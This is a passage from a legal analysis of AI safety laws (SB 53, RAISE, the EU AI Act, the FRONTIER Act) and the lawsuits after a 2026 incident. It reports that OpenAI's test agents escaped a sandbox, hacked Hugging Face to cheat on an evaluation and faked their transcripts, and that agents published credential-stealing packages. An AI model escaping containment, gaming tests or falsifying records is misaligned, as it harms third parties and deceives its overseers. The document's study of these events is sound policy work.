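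It also matters who has to guess what an open term means. A company that works with dangerous chemicals every day should know more about them than legislators do, and it can pay people to follow the case law. Frontier developers are much more like that company than like Papachristou and her friends, who were going to a nightclub. But expertise helps with notice only if the court will reach similar conclusions, which is Waldron's condition, and when experts disagree, they can't predict which of them a judge will believe.

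The remaining condition is that people can get guidance before they act. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares written principles for AI systems with statutes, and argues that the value of open wording depends on the institutions available to guard against misreading it, such as precedent, appeals and agencies that issue detailed rules. A new negligence standard may have no precedents until somebody has been hurt and sued. Flipside's owners had more guidance, because the village attorney had written guidelines explaining what counted as a pipe or a roach clip, and they could have asked him about any item they were still unsure of.

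## What AI safety statutes define and what they leave open

In September 2025 the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't specify how safe a model must be. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

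The statute's main terms fall into three groups:

| Group | Terms in SB 53 | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by number | More than 10^26 operations in training; more than $500 million in annual revenue; more than 50 people killed or seriously injured; more than $1 billion in property damage | Which operations count, and how likely the deaths or damage must be |
| Borrowed from older law | Murder, assault, extortion and theft; "materially false or misleading" statements | What state of mind to attribute to a machine, and to whom a false statement must matter |
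| Left open | "Foreseeable and material risk"; "evading the control" of the developer or user; "deceptive techniques"; "cyberattack" | Almost everything beyond the plain cases |

The definition of "catastrophic risk" uses all three kinds of term. Such a risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or one of the crimes in the table, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

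The threshold of 50 people applies to an event that hasn't happened, and the legislature set no minimum probability for it. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, while another has a 90 per cent chance of contributing to 40 deaths and no other injuries. The expected toll is 10 deaths for the first and 36 for the second. The second can't be a catastrophic risk, because 40 deaths fall below the threshold. The first can be, if a court considers a 1 in 1,000 chance "material".

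SB 53's wording is probably not vague enough for a court to strike down. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court objected to estimating the risk posed by an imagined ordinary case of a crime, whereas a court applying SB 53 would consider a real model and its safeguards.

### Crimes without a criminal

By using the names of existing crimes, the legislature avoided having to foresee every way a model might steal, since California's courts already know what theft is. But theft depends on a state of mind, which is why it mattered whether Joseph Morissette honestly thought the bomb casings were abandoned. An AI agent at a bank might misread its instructions and move $2 billion out of customers' accounts. A person who did the same would be a thief if they did it knowingly, but not if they did it by mistake. SB 53 requires a court to ask whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it,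 but doesn't specify whether to imagine that human acting knowingly or by mistake. The court would have to look for something like knowledge in the agent's records, or decide that "conduct" means only the outward act.

The list also omits manslaughter. A human operator who carelessly released a gas from a chemical plant and killed 60 people might be guilty of manslaughter, but usually not of murder. The risk of an AI system doing the same would therefore fall outside the definition, unless the system had also evaded someone's control. The legislators seem to have had deliberate crimes in mind rather than carelessness like Menlove's with his haystack.

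"Cyberattack" is undefined, and it is not the name of a long-established crime. The legislature could have referred to California's existing, detailed statute on computer crime.

SB 53's ban on false statements borrows from fraud law and so inherits the dispute about materiality that the Supreme Court left open in *Kousisis*. A test result might matter a great deal to a regulator but not at all to a customer, and the statute does not specify whose view counts. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless statement is therefore not exempt, which makes the ban closer to negligence than to fraud.

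Older cases on what makes a lie material won't help judges much elsewhere in the statute, because the legislature also used the word "material" for risks, contributions to harm and changes to a framework. Those cases offer very little guidance on, for example, what makes a one-in-a-thousand risk material.

### When developers must report

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

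- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- "Loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

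The requirement of injury makes the first and third kinds much easier to apply and gives developers clearer notice, but the state loses some of the early warnings that an incident reporting system exists to collect. For example, a foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model, and the company would have no duty to report the theft under SB 53 until someone was hurt. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns included narrowing some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

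"Critical safety incident" has two meanings within the same act. In the chapter that protects whistleblowers, the term also covers the theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage.

Deception is the only kind of incident that developers may have to report before anyone is harmed, and it is also the hardest to identify. If a model reports that it has run a safety check when it hasn't, its developer must decide whether this was deception or a mistake, whether the model was trying to subvert monitoring, and whether the episode shows that a catastrophe has become more likely. If it happened during a test of something else, such as hacking skill, the developer must also decide whether that test was "designed to elicit this behavior", a question that arose in practice with the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Two honest companies could easily reach different conclusions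 about whether to file a report.

### Terms that developers define for themselves

SB 53 leaves some of the most important decisions to the developers. Each large developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer writes its own rules for terms the statute leaves open, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow them.

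One good reason for this is that developers know far more than legislators about what their models can do and what precautions cost, which was the starting assumption of Kotowski and colleagues' model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies while trusting companies to design suitable practices. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

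But this arrangement also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. The attorney general can easily prove that a company broke a promise to delay any release until two outside laboratories have tested the model, but may have almost nothing to enforce if the company promised only "appropriate testing". A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Markets and public opinion might discourage empty frameworks, but SB 53 itself does little to prevent them.

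### What 10^26 operations measures

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its weights repeatedly while it processes a huge amount of text. For the usual kinds of model, engineers estimate the number of arithmetical operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If N is a trillion and D is 17 trillion, training takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, and the model just crosses California's threshold.

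This number has some of the advantages of a speed limit. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. The legislature also told California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to favour definitions that are simple, can be applied early, and can be verified by outsiders. These are sensible criteria for giving developers fair notice.

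The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, and it becomes a worse one over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take an eighth of that in 2028, and SB 53 would no longer cover a new model with the same abilities. As chips get cheaper, more companies would also cross the threshold with models well behind the best, which would still count as frontier models under the law.

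Covering a harmless model by mistake matters less than missing a dangerous one. A company that crosses the threshold but has too little revenue to count as large only has to publish basic facts about its model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and follow the rules on incidents and false statements. If the law misses a dangerous model, nobody has to report anything about it.

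The count also ends with training, so it doesn't rise when a developer gets better results from an existing model by giving it longer to work on each problem or by running hundreds of copies as a team.

Even a numerical threshold can have open texture, because someone has to decide what to count. Under SB 53, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to have a large model write practice problems and solutions, then trains a new, smaller model on them using 5 × 10^25. The text doesn't settle whether the operations used to write the problems and solutions count. If they do, the new model is over the 10^26 threshold, and otherwise it is at half of it.

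A developer that avoids the law by training less is like a driver who slows to 54 to obey a 55 mph limit, because its model will usually be weaker. Moving the work into steps that might not count toward the compute threshold is more like what Enron's managers did when they structured deals to keep debt off the company's books. Few companies would bother to do this under SB 53, which requires little more than disclosure, but more would be tempted if a legislature attached expensive safety duties to the same threshold.

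The revenue threshold has a more obvious gap. A laboratory that spent billions of dollars of investors' money on a very capable model but sold nothing would not need a framework. Lawmakers widened this gap when they raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

They also made the definitions harder to update. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but now the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. This keeps a politically important decision with elected lawmakers, but an outdated number will remain in force until they vote to change it.

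### The same words in other laws

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that her state's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The original bill had banned developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops that ban and copies California's definitions almost word for word. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, which may discourage them from writing frameworks with little content.

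Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also copies the thresholds, crimes and open terms, but adds a yearly outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Because the three states' texts match, a California ruling on "loss of control" could persuade an Illinois judge, though it would not bind her. Any mistake in the shared definition, such as the omission of manslaughter, would also appear in all three statutes.

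The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies less on a fixed compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. The Act thus uses a rule for ordinary cases and a standard for cases the rule gets wrong. This adapts to changing technology much better than a fixed number does, but it gives companies near the threshold less certainty.

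Europe's other definitions are much broader than California's. Systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A "serious incident" can be a single death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. That last category incorporates an entire body of law that courts are still developing.

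The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but remove the injury requirement for two kinds of incident, theft of a model's weights and "loss of control". This would give the government much earlier warnings. It would also make "loss of control" much harder to apply, because developers could no longer ignore doubtful cases in which nobody was injured.

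The bill defines large developers partly by their spending, which narrows but does not close the gap left by California's revenue test. A large developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and also had more than $50 million in revenue. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This is hard to justify, since the same provision requires the official to consider efficiency advances, which could make smaller training runs dangerous.

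Two of its other definitions would cause more trouble:

- **"Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation."** This means enough precautions to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It resembles Hand's formula but asks a different question. Suppose a model brings $100 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm, and a $1 million precaution would halve the harm. The model passes the bill's test without the precaution, whereas under Hand's formula its developer would plainly be negligent.
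- **"Imminent catastrophic risk."** This would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, and it means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. But a catastrophic risk is already only a risk of future harm. Read literally, any model that poses one today poses a "present" one, so the word "imminent" adds nothing. A court would probably insist on more urgency than that, especially because wilfully violating an order would be a crime.

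The bill's future is doubtful. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026 and that in September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won the House, and Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to become the committee's chairman in January. If the bill has not passed by January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If it passes, it would replace much of the three state laws, which are listed as its targets in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped write the bill.

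### Who can bring a case

| Law | Who can seek penalties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
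| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for violating an emergency order | Bill, in committee in September 2026 |

(The Illinois penalties come from the text that the state's Senate passed.)

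California's SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the statute but faces no penalty under it. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

New York's statute and the Illinois bill, as the Senate passed it, each include a clause stating that violations give private people no right to sue. California's SB 53 has no such clause, though only the attorney general can seek its penalties. A customer who lost money because of a false safety claim might therefore try to sue under California's general law against unfair business practices, which sometimes lets private people rely on violations of other statutes.

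Leaving enforcement to one official has some advantages. The official can ignore trivial breaches, and developers don't have to fear a lawsuit from everyone who reads an open term differently. But few cases will reach the courts. The meaning of "reasonable care" became clearer because hundreds of thousands of injured people could bring claims, and even then most of the claims settled. Under the state AI laws, three attorneys general will supervise a handful of large developers, and both sides will often have reasons to settle. A settlement would give the next developer no ruling on what "evading the control" means.

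Courts might get to interpret these terms through other kinds of lawsuits. All three states preserved existing rights under other laws, so someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, and might use a violation of SB 53 as evidence of carelessness. But a developer can violate many of its duties, such as filing a report on time, without injuring anyone.

In California, employees who work on safety can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger. An employee only has to show "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A judge could therefore rule for the employee without deciding whether the risk was real, but would probably have to explain what makes such a belief reasonable. The first judicial account of what "catastrophic risk" means could therefore come from an employment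 case.

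## The Hugging Face break-in as a test of defined and undefined terms

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and an internal prototype it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a server, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There they obtained information that would help them cheat on the test. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, until Hugging Face detected and stopped them. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it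 about the attack.

California could apply the definitions it had just written for such events. It could also use much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which do not mention AI models or agents.

### What the new definitions missed

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Going through the four kinds of "critical safety incident" shows why.

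| Kind of incident | What happened in July | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in injury | The agents took test information | Any reported theft of weights, and any injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack on one company | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
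| Loss of control that causes injury | OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents | Injury |
| Deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents evaded controls, and some falsified records of what they had done | Possibly nothing |

Bad publicity could not have raised the attack's damage over the $1 billion threshold either. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

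In the third row, only the injury requirement kept the definition from applying. This gap has little to do with open texture, because lawmakers had considered loss of control and narrowed the definition during negotiations. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

The fourth row is harder. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from a legal research institute, says that some agents faked their own transcripts, which sounds like deceiving the developer. The definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, but OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking rather than deception, and it evidently didn't expect the agents to leave. So the answer probably depends on whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' ability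 to break into a company without human help is some evidence of such a risk, but this attack came nowhere near killing 50 people. LawAI thinks no developer can make this judgment with confidence. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but less obvious than for the other three rows.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers the break-in. The law covers incidents involving frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that public data doesn't confirm whether OpenAI used that many to train the model mainly responsible.

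### Does a hacker harm property?

The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" involving their most capable models, and four kinds of harm can make an incident serious. LawAI rules out three of them because nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The fourth is serious harm to property or the environment, but property in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

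The mismatch arose because legislators first wrote the definition for AI systems built for a particular purpose. After ChatGPT appeared, they added rules for general-purpose models and reused the old definition without adapting it. Reusing a definition saves a legislature work only if the definition also fits the new rules.

The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents. Its examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the victim. This reading fits the purpose of the reporting duty. But the guidelines don't bind courts, and a court might think the Commission has rewritten the definition instead of interpreting it.

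The Act may also not apply to a model that a company never puts on the European market, such as the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement made it easier to argue for reporting the incident, although OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, when the incident was already under way.

OpenAI reported the break-in to European regulators, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It may have had good legal grounds for treating the two differently. Still, when the duty to report is this uncertain, the company largely decides what regulators hear about.

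### "Unfair", "fraudulent" and a nuisance

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and courts have given each word its own test. An unlawful practice breaks some other law. A fraudulent practice is likely to deceive the public, even if the business didn't mean to deceive anybody, so the word is much broader here than in criminal law. The test for "unfair" is the least settled. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it goes against a policy the legislature has already adopted. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California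 Supreme Court complained that the existing definitions of "unfair" gave businesses too little guidance, but it replaced them only for disputes between competitors.

Bonta's allegation of deception looks easiest to prove. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. A judge could compare what OpenAI said with what it did, without deciding how safe a test ought to be. OpenAI might answer that a promise of "robust" monitoring is too general to be false. Vague safety frameworks have the same weakness under SB 53.

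A public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants the court to weigh the potential harm against the social value of OpenAI's conduct. Lawyers traditionally used the term for things like blocked roads and foul smells, and courts disagree about how broadly it applies. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld an order making Sherwin-Williams and two other companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the term to the marketing of opioids.

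OpenAI's agents attacked only a handful of organisations, so California has to explain why the danger is public. The state argues that the next loss of control could threaten almost anything that relies on a computer or the internet. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments.

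The result may depend on what the judge weighs the danger against. If she weighs it against all the benefits of advanced AI, OpenAI could easily win. The state wants her to weigh it against the value of *unsafe* testing, which is roughly the time and money that OpenAI saved by not containing its agents better. The state's comparison is more useful, and it is the one in Hand's formula.

### Who could have foreseen it?

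Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" when announcing it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who had no reason to make excuses for OpenAI, also found it "very weird and unprecedented", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

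These descriptions are compatible. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents do this before, but Menlove was careless because he had five weeks of warnings about his haystack, whether or not one had ever caught fire before. According to the complaint, OpenAI had been warning the world about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A judge should be wary of hindsight, but warnings that a company wrote before the event are better evidence than anyone's sense afterwards that it was bound to happen.

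OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. If other labs were equally lax, that wouldn't necessarily excuse OpenAI, just as other tug companies' habits didn't settle whether the owners of the *T.J. Hooper* had to provide radios. The reply is stronger as a complaint about fair notice, because in June 2026 no lawyer could have told OpenAI exactly how secure its test environment had to be before its testing stopped being "unfair".

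The penalties are uncertain too. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the judge counted every misleading message that reached every customer, the total could be enormous. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the other things Bonta wants, which are an order to change how it works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. As of 17 November no court had ruled on any of his claims.

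### "No human directed"

OpenAI has said that the attack shows agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). California had barred one version of the defence this might suggest before the attack. Under a provision in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (quoted in the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

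The provision removes an excuse, but it doesn't make the developer liable for everything its agents do. The person suing must still prove each part of the claim, and the company may still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The wording fits a case brought by Hugging Face, which the agents harmed. It fits Bonta's case less well because he sues on behalf of the public, and a court may have to decide whether the public counts as "the plaintiff".

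It also doesn't settle what to do about laws that require intent. This issue came up in the first lawsuit over the break-in, which the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed before the state sued. The group says OpenAI broke a California anti-hacking statute that prohibits intentionally accessing computers and taking information from them without permission. Breaking that statute would make OpenAI's conduct "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

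The agents plainly got in without permission. But who intended it? Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose paper Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises, point out that courts have long attributed intentions to corporations, which have no minds of their own. They suggest that a court deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional should consider five things:

- how far the system went beyond what anyone told it to do
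- how persistently it pursued its goal past obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how well anyone can explain its behaviour
- where it was operating

The agents would score highly on the first two factors, but these describe how determined the agents were and are weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI wanted. OpenAI could argue that the further the agents strayed from their instructions, the less their conduct reflected the company's intentions. It could also say that it is disputing part of the claim, not raising the forbidden defence. A court should be careful about stretching "intentionally", because people can go to prison under the same statute.

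### Plaintiffs whom nobody hacked

The non-profit group's right to sue is also in doubt. California voters decided in 2004 that private parties may sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and the group knows of no AI agent that has ever hacked it. It could try to rely on a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association count as a loss the staff time it had spent opposing an insurer's policy. The California Political Review reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

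Hugging Face would have had a much simpler case, but it indicated that it wouldn't take legal action, and Nvidia, the chip maker, then agreed to buy it. The group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said this convinced him that somebody else had to sue. Negligence law grew because people like May Donoghue had their own reasons to go to court. If AI companies' victims are often their business partners, those with the clearest claims may rarely sue.

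Whitmer is also one of the lawyers behind a broader suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The groups open with the July attack and argue that none of the companies has a reliable way to control its systems. They rely heavily on the defendants' own statements, including Anthropic's to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

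A word like "unfair" lets someone challenge a risk that no legislature has listed, before anybody dies. But in this suit it also leaves one judge in San Francisco to decide, with almost no guidance from the statute, whether the leading AI companies are developing their technology too dangerously.

### Florida asks for a licence

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the break-in, mainly over harm to people who used ChatGPT. Its claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, cited the Hugging Face attack and later incidents in asking for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the trial ends. Among other things, he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions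 on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion, in which he told the company he was "answering your cry for help", because its leaders had asked governments to act.

People who want a temporary injunction usually have to show that they will probably win and that waiting would do them harm that money couldn't repair. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* reports Uthmeier's argument that the state needs to show only that it will probably win, because Florida's trade practices statute expressly lets it ask for injunctions. If he is right, a court could halt the work before anyone has fully tested the evidence.

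OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also wanted rules for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* casts doubt on whether such an order would have force outside Florida, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

A judge who granted this part of the motion would in effect create a licensing system for AI models. Somebody would have to choose the independent experts and decide what they should approve. Courts are good at deciding whether a company misled its customers, but a legislature is much better placed to design a licensing system and can do so for every developer at once.

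### Back to the legislature

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or under evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that evade a developer's own controls.

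Some reports treated this as a reversal, but Diario TI calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor asked for harmonised rules without naming SB 53. OpenAI may also have a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an outside view that smaller competitors could struggle with costs that OpenAI can absorb. Such a motive wouldn't make the proposal wrong, but the proposal has a weakness: its monitoring duty describes the July attack almost exactly, and the next incident may look quite different.

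LawAI proposes a broader change. Developers would have to report when a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously or circumvents their controls, when there is unauthorised access to unreleased weights, and when critical infrastructure is disrupted, even if no harm followed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so nobody would need to count the operations used to train an internal prototype. LawAI prefers these categories because people can observe such events, whereas it is difficult to judge whether an event "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers would also have to report anything they believe is important to public safety, and the state could add categories by regulation.

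One of these categories may be too broad. Tom's Hardware says OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If developers had to report every small circumvention of a control separately within 15 days, the state's emergency office could easily miss the serious ones. Developers could instead report minor cases in batches, but someone would have to define "minor".

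California's government has accepted that the definition needs revision. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like this one. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's report by Ziosi and others still listed better reporting of serious incidents among what California would need to secure. The federal FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would count a loss of control even without an injury.

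### How much one break-in can prove

The July attack is good evidence against making developers report a loss of control only after someone gets hurt. It is weak evidence against definitions in general, because the definition "an autonomous cyberattack by a model" would have covered the attack. Europe's difficulty came from reusing a definition that legislators had written for something else.

The evidence in favour of open terms is weaker than the number of lawsuits suggests, because anyone can file a complaint that calls something unfair. If California's judges reject the nuisance claim and find OpenAI's safety promises too vague to be false, relying on these old terms will have achieved little beyond publicity. If they accept either claim, other developers will learn something about what the law requires, though perhaps only after years of appeals.

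The two kinds of law also do different jobs, so the state can use both. A reporting duty should produce information within 15 days, so engineers must decide quickly whether to file, and a definition helps them do that. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack. That delay matters less for a lawsuit, since its purpose is to decide who was responsible and what should change.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in, and OpenAI chose to publish an account of it, so neither kind of law led to its discovery or disclosure. The state learned of the more than 80 losses of control from OpenAI's answers to the attorney general's office, not from reports under SB 53. Bonta says the company still hasn't given him the details.

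## Whether a duty of reasonable care can govern catastrophic AI risk

Some legislators have wanted to go beyond disclosure and require frontier developers to take reasonable care. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An earlier draft had demanded "reasonable assurance" of safety, but lawmakers replaced this with "reasonable care", a phrase courts already knew. The bill also listed factors for courts to consider, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with its competitors'. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so his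 veto is little evidence about whether the duty would have worked.

The idea returned in September 2026, in talks between the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". According to an earlier Reuters report, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", and could go to federal court if the government blocked a model. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

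Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and the negotiators do not appear to have published a text since. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on the core of a bill or whether it should override state laws. President Trump has also suggested that he wouldn't sign one.

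### What a statute would add

Trump's stated reason is that existing authorities give the government adequate tools. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI companies, makes a similar argument. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), he argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to regulate AI while Washington is gridlocked.

They have a point, because AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, imposes it on anyone whose activities could foreseeably injure people or damage property. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law.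 Two years later OpenAI's agents did escape from a test environment, but caused far less damage.

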